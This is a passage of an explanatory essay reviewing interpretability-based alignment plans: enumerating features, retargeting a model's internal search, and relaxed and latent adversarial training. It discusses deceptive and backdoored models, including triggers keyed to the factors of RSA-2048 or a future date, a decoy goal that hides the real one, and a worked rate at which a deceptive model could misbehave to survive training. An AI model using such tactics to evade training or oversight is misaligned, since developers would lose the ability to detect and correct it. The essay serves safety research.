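If researchers had a complete list of a million features, one person checking a feature every minute without stopping would finish in just under two years. A thousand people working at the same pace could finish in less than a day.

But features act together, so a feature that looks harmless alone may be dangerous alongside another. The number of pairs is

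$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 \times 999{,}999}{2} \approx 5 \times 10^{11}.$$

At one pair of features a minute, one person would need about 950,000 years to go through every pair, and a team of a thousand would need about 950 years. Going through every group of three would take one person more than 300 billion years.

Most features probably have little to do with each other. If each one interacted strongly with only a hundred others, there would be 50 million pairs to check, which the team could do in about five weeks. The plan therefore depends on finding structure among the features that lets researchers skip most of the work, as Olah recognizes. Features are supposed to save researchers from having to examine the vast number of possible activations, and if there are too many features, researchers will have to find a similar way to simplify the features themselves.

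The simplest structure he describes is a feature family. Image models have curve detectors for many angles, and the weights that build them rotate with the curves. Someone who understands one detector and the rule for rotating it understands the rest. His team has also seen signs of families in language models, such as neurons for a particular token in a particular language. If a family like that covered 10,000 tokens in 50 languages, one rule would describe half a million features.

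Weights could also show which features belong together. Some image models have separate branches, and related features tend to be in the same one. For example, most of the curve detectors may be in one branch and the detectors for three-dimensional shapes in another. Olah and his colleagues found similar groups in the weights of models without branches. If language models have such groups, researchers could concentrate on the ones that matter for deception. However, the pattern fades in the later layers of image models, and Olah says his team doesn't see it in language models. He suspects that superposition hides it, because features stored on top of one another interfere least when they are unrelated.

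Researchers could save more work if different models learn the same features, which Olah calls universality. In the best case, they could make something like a periodic table of features and reuse it for each new model. In the worst case, they would have to study a few important models and hope these stopped changing every year.

Olah cites induction heads as evidence that small parts can explain large effects. These are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. They form at about the same time during training, and the model's error visibly drops when they do. But researchers could already measure this sudden improvement by asking models to copy random sequences, and Charbel-Raphaël thinks interpretability only added that the improvement coincided with the appearance of the heads.

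These shortcuts all treat many features alike, which is risky when the claim allows no exceptions. If one feature in a family of 500,000 has different connections from the rest, the family rule hides the exception researchers are looking for. They would need to check automatically whether each feature fits the rule, then examine the ones that don't. That seems feasible once the features and weights are known, but most of the structure Olah describes comes from image models, and nobody knows how much of a language model it would cover.

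### Letting AI do the analysis

A computer that made a million checks a second could cover all the pairs in under six days, but groups of three would still take over 5,000 years. Olah thinks there is a significant chance that automation will be very important. AI seems to be improving exponentially, and interpretability may be able to keep up only by using AI itself. He cites work by Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, in which one language model wrote explanations of neurons in another. As far as he knew, researchers would still need to solve superposition to use such methods.

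He would still prefer people to do the work themselves, if possible, partly as a matter of taste. He compares automated interpretability to the computer proof of the four colour theorem, which no person can follow. He also worries about trust, because developers who use one AI to check another for deception need some reason to believe the checker. He thinks there are ways round this, but that many of them would make interpretability likely to fail in the same cases as other safety methods. For instance, developers might train the checker in the same way as the model it inspects. If that training produces a deceptive model, it could produce a deceptive checker too. Olah suggests a compromise in which AI speeds up the research while people verify the important parts.

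Charbel-Raphaël at first called this kind of automation potentially harmful. In his later review, he said the automated work on Claude's features had not been very dangerous and was a good example of automated research.

Anthropic has since trained AI systems called natural language autoencoders to describe activations in plain English. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* (2026) explains that one module turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards both modules when the rebuilt activation matches the original. Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 in a test where the model had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer. The model refused, and its visible reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be a test, but the descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed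 scenario designed to manipulate me".

This gives auditors something to read even without a list of features. But a good reconstruction only shows that the second module can recover the activation from the text. The module may decode the words differently from how a human reader would understand them. The method also only describes activations from inputs someone has run, so it can't by itself support a claim about every input.

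### Whether the list would reveal danger

Charbel-Raphaël called enumerative safety doomed from the start, mainly because no feature is dangerous in itself. A feature that responds to guns could help a model use a gun or spot one in a suitcase. He compared features to atoms, since you can't reliably tell whether something will hurt anyone from the atoms it contains.

Olah and his colleagues had anticipated part of this in a footnote to the 2022 paper. They expected any model that represents the world to represent bad behaviour too, so they hoped to show that deception features take no part in certain circuits, not that the model has none. A model that filters email has to represent fraud, for example, but researchers might be able to show that its fraud features only affect the decision to block a message.

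Moving from features to circuits helps because circuits show what a model does with a feature, though Charbel-Raphaël did not expect the move to be useful. This approach is harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant. If a user asks for a story about a con artist, the assistant needs its deception features to write the con artist's lines. Researchers therefore can't just require that deception features never affect the model's output. They have to distinguish between writing a lie for a character and telling one to the user.

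That difference depends on the word "deliberately". Olah's claim needs the word because nobody could promise that a model will never mislead anyone by mistake, but he admits that it is very unclear how to capture its meaning. One might say that a model deceives deliberately if it represents the truth, predicts that its words will make the user believe something false, and chooses them for that reason. Researchers could look for each of these parts. But this definition would include a model that bluffs in a card game at the user's request and exclude one that doesn't care whether its answers are true. Until someone finds a better definition, even researchers with a complete list of features won't know which circuits to rule out.

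Charbel-Raphaël also argued that dangerous abilities can be made of harmless features. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, probably includes features for the date, its location and what its users need. Removing them would make the model less useful. Studying circuits can deal with such combinations in principle, but researchers would have to check all those pairs and triples of features.

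It is less clear what to do when part of the reasoning happens outside the model. Charbel-Raphaël borrows the example of a system that consults a recipe book and does whatever it says. Inspecting the system would not reveal the recipes. Since Olah's claim covers every situation, researchers would have to show that the system behaves well whatever the book contains. The system might follow harmful recipes without intending harm, and a claim about deliberate behaviour would not cover that danger.

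Several teams have tried something similar by building automatic tools to label all the neurons in image models, but Charbel-Raphaël says this has not changed how people make those models safer in practice. The alignment researcher Abram Demski agreed with him about enumerative safety, at least the version Charbel-Raphaël criticized, but was still considering doing more interpretability work.

### Whether the list could ever be complete

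When an audience member asked Olah what a feature was, he said he had no very compelling definition. He thinks of a feature as a fundamental unit of a network's computation. He doesn't want to define features as things people understand, because models may have concepts that people lack. He can't make his own idea precise, but he thinks such confusion is often productive, since mathematicians also improve their definitions as they go. That is a fair defence of the research, but a safety claim based on a complete list of features needs a definition, because without one nobody can tell whether anything is missing.

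In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Google DeepMind researcher Lewis Smith, giving his own views, examined the assumptions behind such a list. The list can describe a model completely only if directions in the model's activations represent everything it computes with, and each direction has a meaning that people can understand in isolation. Smith thinks there is now plenty of evidence that models represent many things as directions, but he doubts that they represent everything this way.

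He also doubts that there is one correct list of features. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes using three features for colour and three for shape. A sparse autoencoder with spare capacity might instead list nine features, one for each combination, such as "red circle". A large enough autoencoder could list a separate feature for every example in the data, which would explain nothing. In practice, according to *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026), different teams that mapped the same model got different results, and many features were vaguer than their labels.

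Some features may make no sense alone. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a model had a feature like this, someone who looked only at the texts that activated it would struggle to see what it was for. A feature's role can also depend on context. When Smith studied how small models handle relative clauses, he found features that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. Many of these features seemed to have a more specific role in the examples from the whole dataset that activated them most. A label based on those examples would have missed what the features did in the circuit for relative clauses.

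The most worrying possibility for Olah's plan is that some of a model's knowledge may have no corresponding feature. A chess program could look up a rule about how knights move, or it could follow the rule through many small habits without representing it anywhere. Smith takes this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called such knowledge tacit. If a model could deceive people tacitly, researchers might search a complete list of its features and find nothing about deception.

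Sparse autoencoders made Charbel-Raphaël less sure that listing a model's features was impossible, but he still could not see how to turn the list into a safety argument. His best example is a sleeper agent, a model that researchers have trained to behave normally until its input contains a secret trigger. If they train a sparse autoencoder on ordinary text without the trigger, he expects no deception feature to appear.

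This is a serious problem, because the list was supposed to free researchers from relying on samples. If they build it from a sample of activations, it can miss the same things an ordinary test would. Using the neurons themselves, as Cammarata proposes, would avoid part of the problem, since the neurons behind a hidden behaviour exist whether or not anything triggers it. But researchers usually learn what a neuron does by looking at inputs that activate it, and they could easily mislabel one whose trigger they had never seen.

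### How seriously Olah takes the plan

Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative, and says it has a significant chance of failing. In his talk he described it as a "kind of crazy thing to be aiming for", and said he was more worried about superposition than about the size of modern models. A complete list of features would be impossible if much of what is in neural networks is "effectively unobservable dark matter", a possibility he suggested in a remark quoted in *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026).

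Olah does not think that every project should work backwards from the safety goal. He expects researchers in such a young field to learn more by following their curiosity and sense of beauty.

People at Anthropic have since described the aim in broader terms. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that looking inside models might let developers "systematically block all jailbreaks", the prompts that get round a model's safety training, instead of finding them one at a time. Doing so would still mean covering every input. Emmanuel Ameisen, a member of the interpretability team, told O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World* that the team's mandate was basically to understand how the models work. He compared the research to biology, because the team switches off part of a model to see what changes, much as a scientist might to find out how a mouse works. Such experiments can uncover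 a problem, but a claim about every situation would need an argument that also covers untested cases.

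## Giving a model a new goal from inside (retargeting the search)

Olah's plan requires researchers to account for everything in a model. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a use of interpretability that might require much less, which he called retargeting the search. If a model contains a part that makes plans, and developers can find where that part gets its goal, they could replace that goal with a better one and leave the rest of the model alone.

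Wentworth noticed that people kept presenting complicated alignment schemes and then adding that the schemes would work much better with great interpretability tools. He thought anyone with such tools could skip the schemes and use the tools to align the model directly.

### Two assumptions and three steps

The proposal assumes that the model has a usable internal concept of whatever its developers want it to aim for, such as human values, the user's intent, or corrigibility (roughly, accepting correction and shutdown). Wentworth bases this assumption on the natural abstraction hypothesis. *The Plan* (2023), one of his yearly research updates, states the hypothesis as the claim that many kinds of minds, trained or evolved in the same environment, end up with basically the same concepts.

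One of his examples is a gas in a box. Any uncertainty about the molecules grows with each collision, until the only facts that still help to predict the gas are its total energy, its volume and the number of molecules. A superintelligence would have to summarise the gas with the same few numbers as a person. But gases are a favourable case, because the collisions make every other summary useless for prediction. It is much less obvious that anything comparable forces a model to share people's concept of what a user intends.

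Wentworth also assumes that the model contains a general search process, which can look for ways to achieve many different goals. Here he relies on *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which analysed what happens when a trained model is itself an optimiser, a situation it called mesa-optimization.

Given both assumptions, developers would take three steps.

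1. Find the model's internal concept of the chosen target.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search process, or set its input, so that it aims at that concept.

Suppose an assistant has learned to plan for high customer ratings. Developers would find its concept of what the customer wants, locate the part of the assistant that plans, and change that part's goal from high ratings to what the customer wants. The assistant would keep its knowledge and its skill at planning.

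Wentworth calls this a true reduction of the alignment problem. In his view, other schemes tend to move the hard part between black boxes without getting rid of it. Retargeting entirely removes the inner alignment problem, because developers set the goal directly instead of hoping that training produced the right one. It doesn't help with outer alignment, so an assistant that aims at the customer's wishes will help a customer who wants to rob a bank.

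### The weaknesses Wentworth names

Wentworth expected the first step to be more like writing out the target in the model's internal language than picking a concept from a list. Researchers would need experiments to learn which targets that language can express. He guessed that "user intention" would be an easier target than "human values". He also thought developers would have to retarget repeatedly during training, while the search was only partly formed, so that a misaligned model never had time to develop.

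He was more worried about superintelligence. A slightly wrong target could be fatal in a system that pursues it extremely well, so he wanted a target that fails gracefully. He did not think the basic proposal was robust enough to try. Using a weaker model doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because the model has to be competent enough to keep the same target when it revises its picture of the world.

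Either assumption could also turn out to be false. Wentworth offered two consolations. Without shared concepts, many rival schemes would fail too, since they also depend on interpretability. And if dangerous intelligence requires general search, a model without it may not be very dangerous. The second consolation is weak because his critics dispute that premise. A model made mostly of specialised habits might still be able to do great harm, and developers would then have no search to retarget.

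### Search in a maze

Wentworth used "search" to mean any process that can take in any of a wide range of goals and return a plan that does well on it. He clarified this in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022) because many readers thought he meant listing possible plans and keeping the best. Someone planning a trip to the shops, for example, can find a good plan without imagining thousands of trips. She first looks for a gap in her calendar, because her time is scarce and shops are plentiful, and then picks a shop near wherever she will be.

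A maze makes the parts of a search easy to separate. The goal is the square to reach. A standard route-finding algorithm called A* keeps a list of squares it could explore next and gives each square $n$ a score,

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of moves taken to reach $n$ and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the distance still to go. It explores the square with the lowest score first. The estimate is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that steers the search towards promising options.

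One way to get a heuristic is to relax the problem, which means dropping some constraints and solving the easier version. In a maze with no walls, the shortest route is a straight line. If the goal is at $(x_G, y_G)$, the estimate for a square at $(x, y)$ is therefore

$$h = \sqrt{(x - x_G)^2 + (y - y_G)^2}.$$

Suppose the search began at $(0, 4)$ and has reached two squares it could explore from. Their scores depend on where the goal is.

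| Square | Score if the goal is (6, 12) | Score if the goal is (9, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 8), reached in 7 moves | 7 + 5 = 12 | 7 + 10 = 17 |
| (6, 4), reached in 6 moves | 6 + 8 = 14 | 6 + 5 = 11 |

The algorithm continues from $(3, 8)$ with the first goal and from $(6, 4)$ with the second. Only the two numbers $x_G$ and $y_G$ have changed, while the walls, the algorithm and the formula for $h$ are the same. Wentworth hopes that developers could redirect a trained model with a similarly small edit.

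Other heuristics work for only one goal. If someone had recorded the true walking distance from every square to $(6, 12)$, accounting for walls, a search using that record would reach $(6, 12)$ without a wrong turn. The same record would be misleading in a search for $(9, 0)$. Whether retargeting works therefore depends on which kind of heuristic a model has learned.

Wentworth expects heuristics to depend mostly on the environment and much less on the goal, since the same constraints apply to different goals in the same world. For example, a person with little free time should check her calendar first, whether she is planning a holiday or a meeting. Leon Lang commented that "relax the problem" hides some complexity, because one must already understand a problem well to know which constraints to drop. It is much less obvious what to ignore when moderating an online debate than when solving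 a maze, where ignoring the walls is an obvious choice.

### Why training might produce a general search

Wentworth argues, drawing largely on Hubinger and colleagues, that training favours compact solutions. A solution that needs fewer parameters leaves the rest free to vary, so training can reach it in more ways. For a model that faces many kinds of problems, one general planner would need fewer parameters than a separate trick for each. The planner could also call itself on smaller parts of a problem, which only works if it accepts different goals. Thane Ruthenis added that agents keep encountering situations they could not have memorised answers to.

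Ivan Vendrov disputed the point about compactness, arguing that training with a penalty on large weights favours small weights rather than short descriptions. He added that if most parameters were free to vary, engineers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice performance drops dramatically after a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq replied that even half the parameters being free would be a lot, and that small weights and short descriptions might be nearly equivalent.

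Vendrov also noted that a search can call itself only in a network that loops, and a transformer does not loop while computing a single token. Still, he said the post had moved him substantially towards expecting something like A* inside trained models. His point about loops matters less now that models reason at length in text, because each step becomes input for the next. But part of the search then takes place in the text, which has no component for developers to rewire.

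Even if a model contains a search, researchers may not recognise it. According to *Searching for Search*, the range of possible search algorithms seems far larger than the usual examples imply, and nobody knows much about which ones networks learn.

### Shah's objections

In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah called retargeting an interesting baseline but gave two reasons for preferring the complicated schemes. Those schemes don't assume that the model contains a retargetable search, an assumption he thought was probably false of the systems that matter. They also get some benefit from interpretability tools even when those tools are weak. In debate, where two AI systems argue in front of a judge, one could point out that its opponent is thinking about synthesising pathogens. Retargeting can't use such a clue, because it requires finding the search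 first. Wentworth agreed that these were the main points of disagreement.

Another commenter suggested a fallback for developers whose tools can read a search's goal but not rewrite it. The developers could restart training with adjustments, and repeat this until the model acquired the goal they wanted. This would be useful, but they would still have to find the search and read its goal reliably, which is much harder than noticing that a model is thinking about pathogens.

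Shah thought general search was a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with only weak arguments in its favour. He also thought search would take too much computation. A model that can perform $10^{15}$ operations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the work is coming up with them. If the assistant from the earlier example only generates plans that flatter customers, a better standard for choosing among them won't help much.

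Wentworth asked whether Shah was assuming brute force, since algorithms like A* don't need it. Shah said he had A* in mind too, and that its heuristic would have to change along with its goal. He expected powerful systems to need extremely specialised heuristics. Wentworth pointed to relaxation, which produces heuristics for new goals automatically.

Shah then distinguished two designs. In the first, the model is one big search with a single permanent goal, and he saw no reason why training wouldn't fill it with shortcuts specific to that goal. In the second, the model uses search as a subroutine, and another part decides what to search for. The main alignment problem would then lie in that other part. Wentworth said he had roughly the second design in mind.

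Shah also asked whether anyone who fully understood the brain and could edit it would be able to retarget an adult human. He expected not. Wentworth basically thought they could, though the result would be very unlike a normal person. He said people already take on almost arbitrary goals, and gave the example of Benito, a man he knew who had been asked to build a prototype of an office, find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, and ship books abroad by Christmas. Shah replied that something in Benito must decide what to work on next. If developers could replace that part with a fixed goal without crippling the system, he wondered why training would not already have put "reward" there as the fixed goal.

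Wentworth answered that search is recursive. To solve a big problem, a search calls itself on smaller ones, so it constantly has to accept new goals. He proposed that developers change only the outermost call. In the shopping example, the outermost call is "get groceries", and the inner ones include "find a free hour" and "find a shop nearby". If someone changes the outermost call to "visit grandmother", the planner still has to find a free hour, and should do so as before. Another commenter pointed out that changing the wrong call could give the model false beliefs. For example, a model might also use search to work out where a friend is, and developers might redirect that search towards what they would like to be true.

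Shah accepted that a trained model could plausibly be built this way and saw no very strong reason for retargeting to fail if it was. He still wasn't sure where the model's concepts would be, and he expected real systems to be tuned to what they were trained on, with search playing a smaller part. By the end, the two mostly disagreed about which structure training produces. Experiments that look for goals and planning inside networks can help answer that question.

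### The chess engine

Another commenter on the post used the chess program Stockfish to argue that the most efficient systems will be hard to retarget. Stockfish combines a search, which is easy to point at a new goal, with specialised methods for judging whether a move is likely to win. If someone instead wanted it to have as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, its methods for judging moves would no longer help, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. Finding equally good methods for pawns would probably take a new round of learning. Similarly, a model might have a concept of human values and be able to aim at it, yet be poor at predicting how its actions would affect those values in the long run.

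One reply was that such specialised systems would not be general intelligences, which pose most of the extreme risk. A general system needs methods that carry over to unfamiliar tasks. The critic answered that generality doesn't make a system equally good at everything. People are general too, but find it much easier to pursue status than to build large cubes of iron. They also build specialised tools for work they do badly, and a retargeted AI might find it easy to build tools that maximise something measurable but not ones that serve human values.

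The critic and a defender of retargeting then debated how much competition would matter. The defender thought developers could probably retarget all the relevant systems, which would then serve human values inefficiently but well enough. The critic thought even moderate competition would matter, because the efficiency gap could be as large as the one between modern deep learning and the older methods it replaced.

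Stockfish shows that an edit can change a system's goal without giving it the skill to achieve that goal. Retargeting could still make one model safer, since a less capable model with a good goal is better than a highly capable one with a bad goal. But the missing skill is a serious problem for a company that has to compete with unmodified models. It also matters for outer alignment, because the goals people care about most are hard to measure, and training gives models the least practice at achieving them.

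### Models that hide their goals

Retargeting also assumes that developers find the model's real goal. One commenter objected that a deceptive model would try to obscure its goal, so the method works only if the model can't fool the interpretability tools. Such a model might have a decoy that looks like the outermost goal while something else controls its plans, in which case developers would edit the decoy and believe they had succeeded.

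A proposed remedy is to run the tools almost continuously from the start of training and correct a bad goal before the model is capable enough to hide it. This would be expensive, but it fits Wentworth's expectation that developers would retarget a model during training. One supporter thought that early correction might last, because an advanced model with the right goal would act to preserve it.

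Early in training, when a model is still poor at deception, it may not yet understand the goal developers want to give it. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* argues that a system learns a concept only as precisely as its training requires, so its concept of what people care about could be very fuzzy, even if some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. Developers would need to retarget the model after its concept becomes good enough but before it becomes good at deception, and nobody knows whether such a period exists.

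### Whether Wentworth still holds the plan

John Wentworth still supports retargeting the search, though his view has changed. In *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets*, he described moving away from aiming a model directly at human values, but said this hardly altered his research. *The Plan* called retargeting part of his "median happy trajectory", and the plan in his 2025 update still ends with finding a good target among the AI's concepts and retargeting the search. He presents this as one plan in the middle of a large range of possible plans. He works mostly on natural abstraction, which he thinks nearly every workable plan depends on.

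Wentworth does not think current editing methods are good enough. One of them, ROME, changes a small part of a model's weights to alter a fact, for example so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. He says such methods aren't robust, because researchers choose neurons or directions as their units for convenience and don't know which units the network uses. He wants a theory that identifies those units and translates between a model's concepts and people's. In 2025 he said he had made more progress on which abstractions the world favours than on how networks represent them. He thinks such a theory would make interpretability much more powerful even if general search turned out to be uncommon.

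Some commenters on the 2025 update doubted that there is a single goal to replace. One thought that concepts like love and humour depend on the kind of mind that has them, so an AI might not share them. Another argued that a mind's values are spread messily throughout it, and that giving it precise new ones would be about as hard as writing a new mind. A third replied that people can easily ask themselves what they would do with different goals, and that the resulting plans are not much worse than their usual ones. An edit to a model might start the same process and keep it going.

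The second commenter accepted that this could work for ten minutes but doubted that it could last. Suppose someone edited a person to spend 50 years alone on an island working on a hard problem in number theory. Sooner or later she would ask why she was doing it. An editor could try to remove that question, but it probably comes from the same habits of thought that a good mathematician needs to keep asking which questions are worth pursuing. After several hours of looking for a way around this, the commenter still thought long-term retargeting would be very difficult, but had become somewhat more hopeful about aiming a mind at a well-defined research problem if it worked at perhaps a tenth of its full effort.

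## Training against situations no one can construct (relaxed adversarial training)

Relaxed adversarial training penalises a model for misbehaviour it would show in some situation, even if nobody can produce that situation. Developers have to work out when the model would misbehave, but they don't have to find its goal, as they would to retarget it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed the idea. Hubinger developed it in 2019 in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, and at the time he considered it the most promising approach to inner alignment.

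### The gap in ordinary adversarial training

In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary (a person, a program or another model) searches for inputs that make a model fail. Developers train the model to handle those inputs correctly, and the adversary searches again. If the adversary could find every bad input, the finished model would behave well on all of them.

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research trained a classifier to catch text in which somebody gets injured, while people tried to write injuries that it would miss. The writers had a tool that highlighted the words that mattered most to the classifier and suggested replacements. On ordinary text the failure rate was about 0.003%, but adversarial training only doubled the time someone with the tool needed to find a new failure, from 13 minutes to 26.

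Those adversaries could at least write down any input they thought of. In Christiano's example, the adversary knows which input would cause trouble but can't produce it. RSA-2048 is a huge number from a public factoring challenge, the product of two primes that nobody knows. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains those primes. Even an adversary who understood the model perfectly would have to factor the number to make it misbehave, so the model would pass every test. If someone later published the factors, any copy of the model that read them would misbehave.

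This example is contrived, but a deceptive model could use any condition that is easier to check than to fake. It might wait until 2030, for example. Testers can put that date in a prompt, but they can't write that year's news in advance. Hubinger also considers a model that waits for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. Nobody knows whether any input would trigger that model.

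### Describing the situation instead

Christiano proposed making the adversary's job easier by asking it only for a description of the situation, which he calls a pseudo-input. For example, anyone can write the pseudo-input "The input contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer who understood the model could judge what it would do in that situation, and training could penalise the model based on that judgment.

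The overseer also needs to know what counts as misbehaviour. Christiano wants a notion of acceptable behaviour that meets two conditions. Developers should be happy with any model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average, and requiring acceptable behaviour should not make a hard training problem much harder. Honest mistakes are acceptable, and so is doing nothing useful. For example, an assistant that handles a company's invoices behaves acceptably if it pays one twice by accident, but not if it secretly sends money to an account it controls. The worst-case claim is therefore much more modest, because the model doesn't have to be right about every invoice.

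Christiano sets two conditions for pseudo-inputs as well:

1. It must still be easy enough for the model never to behave unacceptably on any of them.
2. If there are any on which the model does behave unacceptably, the adversary must be able to find one easily.

These conditions conflict. Allowing broader descriptions helps the adversary, but no model could pass if the adversary could propose "inputs that would make this model want to kill everyone". Christiano would therefore restrict which descriptions the adversary can propose.

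Hubinger preferred to weight each description by its probability. Let $\alpha$ be the description that the adversary proposes, let $x$ be an input, and let $C(M,x)$ mean that the model $M$ behaves unacceptably on $x$. The penalty is

$$L_M = P(\alpha(x) \mid x \sim \text{deploy}) \cdot P(C(M,x) \mid \alpha(x),\, x \sim \text{deploy}).$$

The first factor is the probability that an input in deployment fits the description, and the second is the probability that the model misbehaves on such an input. Hubinger also gives a version that covers a whole deployment instead of a single input. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 5% chance that the factors of RSA-2048 will appear while the model is in use, and a 90% chance that the model would then misbehave. The penalty is $0.05 \times 0.9 = 0.045$, and training can reduce it without anyone factoring the number. The description about killing everyone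 no longer needs a special rule, because a good model would almost never meet an input that fits it.

The penalty is never higher than the model's true risk, and it equals that risk only if the description covers every situation in which the model would fail. Suppose a model has a thousand unrelated triggers, each with a 0.01% chance of turning up. Its total risk is nearly 10%, but a description of any one trigger gives a penalty of only 0.01%. The adversary could avoid this by proposing "any input on which the model behaves unacceptably". Hubinger allows that, but then the adversary contributes nothing, and whoever estimates the probabilities has to work out when the model would fail.

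In his proposal, the same overseer plays the adversary and estimates the probabilities. The overseer is an "amplified" version of the model, for example a person who can consult the model while answering questions. The amplification is meant to keep the overseer more capable than the model, but it also means the model takes part in its own oversight.

### What a clean training record is worth

If a model has behaved well throughout training, developers might wonder why they need an overseer. Hubinger calculated how much they could infer from such a record in a favourable case, where every step in training and deployment is drawn independently from the same distribution.

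Let $p$ be the probability that the model behaves acceptably at each step, and suppose that developers start out considering every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 equally likely. After $m$ acceptable training steps, Bayes' rule gives $p$ the probability density $(m+1)p^m$. For any particular $p$, the chance that all $n$ deployment steps are acceptable is $p^n$. Averaging over $p$ gives

$$\int_0^1 p^n\,(m+1)\,p^m\,dp = \frac{m+1}{m+n+1},$$

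so the chance of at least one failure in deployment is

$$1 - \frac{m+1}{m+n+1} = \frac{n}{m+n+1}.$$

After a million training steps without a failure, the chance of a failure is about 1% over the next 10,000 steps and about 50% over the next million. To keep the chance at 1% over a billion deployment steps, developers would need about 99 billion training steps without a failure.

Hubinger notes that this starting assumption is conservative, since developers may have good reason to expect failures to be rare. The risk also falls quickly if a disaster requires more than one failure. If it takes two, the risk is roughly squared, so 1% becomes about 0.01%. For failures that happen at random, a long record without failures and some room for error might therefore be enough.

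A deceptive model breaks the assumption that training and deployment are alike, because it checks for differences between them. If the factors of RSA-2048 never appear in training, then a model that behaves well for a million training steps gives no evidence of what it will do when an input contains them.

If a deceptive model could not tell training from deployment, the calculation would work again. Its best strategy would be to misbehave at random, rarely enough to have a decent chance of surviving training. To maximise its chance of getting through $m$ training steps and then misbehaving at least once in $n$ deployment steps, it would choose the probability $p$ of behaving well on each step that maximises $p^m(1-p^n)$. If it got through training, its chance of misbehaving in deployment would be $n/(m+n)$, almost exactly the same as before. With a million training steps and 10,000 deployment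 steps, it would misbehave about once in a million steps and have a 37% chance of a clean training record. But developers would have to remove every difference between training and deployment that the model could detect. The model might also save its misbehaviour for the inputs where it could do the most damage.

### What the overseer would have to know

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* lists four conditions for the oversight to work:

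1. If the overseer thinks a model's risk of unacceptable behaviour is below the chosen limit, it really is.
2. If a model's risk is above the limit, some description would convince the overseer of this.
3. The adversary can find that description without too much difficulty.
4. Training can find a good model that the overseer can be confident is good.

The first condition requires the overseer to judge situations that it can't observe. Hubinger argues that this might still be feasible. The overseer can ignore any condition that the model can't detect, because such a condition can't affect the model's behavior. And since the overseer is built from the model, it should have information about every condition that the model can detect. That only follows if the overseer can access all of the model's information, which may be difficult if the model conceals some of it.

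The second and third conditions are easier to meet if the overseer distrusts every model by default. A bad model then can't pass just by being hard to read. The adversary only has to suggest a plausible failure that the readable parts of the model don't rule out.

The same distrust makes the fourth condition the hardest. A perfectly safe model that nobody can read would get much the same penalty as a deceptive one. The proposal only works if some model is safe, capable and readable enough for the overseer to confirm its safety, and if training can find that model. Hubinger calls this the most critical condition. He thinks the rest of the proposal should mostly work if there is a way to make models this transparent, and that otherwise the proposal has little chance.

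Interpretability's fairly precise job here is to give the overseer more information about the model than the model has about itself, at least on questions that bear on misbehaviour. In particular, the overseer must be able to predict what the model would do in situations nobody can set up. Current tools are far from this, since they often fail to explain a model's behaviour even on prompts researchers can run.

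Hubinger describes three ways to make a model more transparent. Developers can inspect it after training, reward transparency during training, or design its architecture to be easier to read. He expects them to need some combination. For example, they might build a model with separate parts for its knowledge of the world, its planning and its objective. The overseer would then check that the objective is good and that the other parts aren't biased towards particular values. Shah's doubts about retargeting apply here too, since powerful models may not divide up neatly. As an alternative, Hubinger suggests training a model that only makes predictions and verifying that it has no objective.

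An overseer built from a bad model may also be bad. Hubinger suggests using an earlier version of the model that developers still trust as the overseer, and checking often enough that the new version has no time to learn to fool it. If a model would need 1,000 training steps to learn this, developers could check it after 999. If they found a problem, they could locate the step where it began by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about ten inspections, and then retrain from just before that point. The procedure doesn't have to work on every bad model, as long as it stops training from reaching the ones it can't handle.

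Hubinger argued in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) that putting oversight into training is attractive mainly because a penalty throughout training could steer the model away from deception before it starts. A later inspection may face a model that is already hiding its deception. He warned that the model might instead learn to satisfy the overseer without becoming safe.

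### Changing the activations instead of the input

Nobody has an overseer that meets Hubinger's conditions, but researchers have tried a simpler version of the idea called latent adversarial training. The adversary alters the model's activations while it processes an ordinary input, and developers train the model to behave well anyway. Charbel-Raphaël liked this end goal best. The model that misbehaves when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 probably has some internal record of whether they have appeared. An adversary who could switch that record on would not need the factors to make the model misbehave.

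The main early study is by Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. They divide a network into two parts. The first, $f$, turns an input $x_i$ into activations at a chosen layer, and the second, $g$, turns those activations into an output. If $y_i$ is the correct output, $\mathcal{L}$ measures the error and $\theta$ stands for all the weights, ordinary adversarial training solves

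$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i + \delta_i)),\, y_i\big),$$

and latent adversarial training solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

In both, the adversary looks for the change $\delta_i$ that causes the largest error, and training adjusts the weights to reduce that error. The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the changes small. The only difference is that the second adversary makes its change after $f$, inside the network. Some of the resulting activations could never come from a real input. Like pseudo-inputs, they let training cover situations that nobody can construct.

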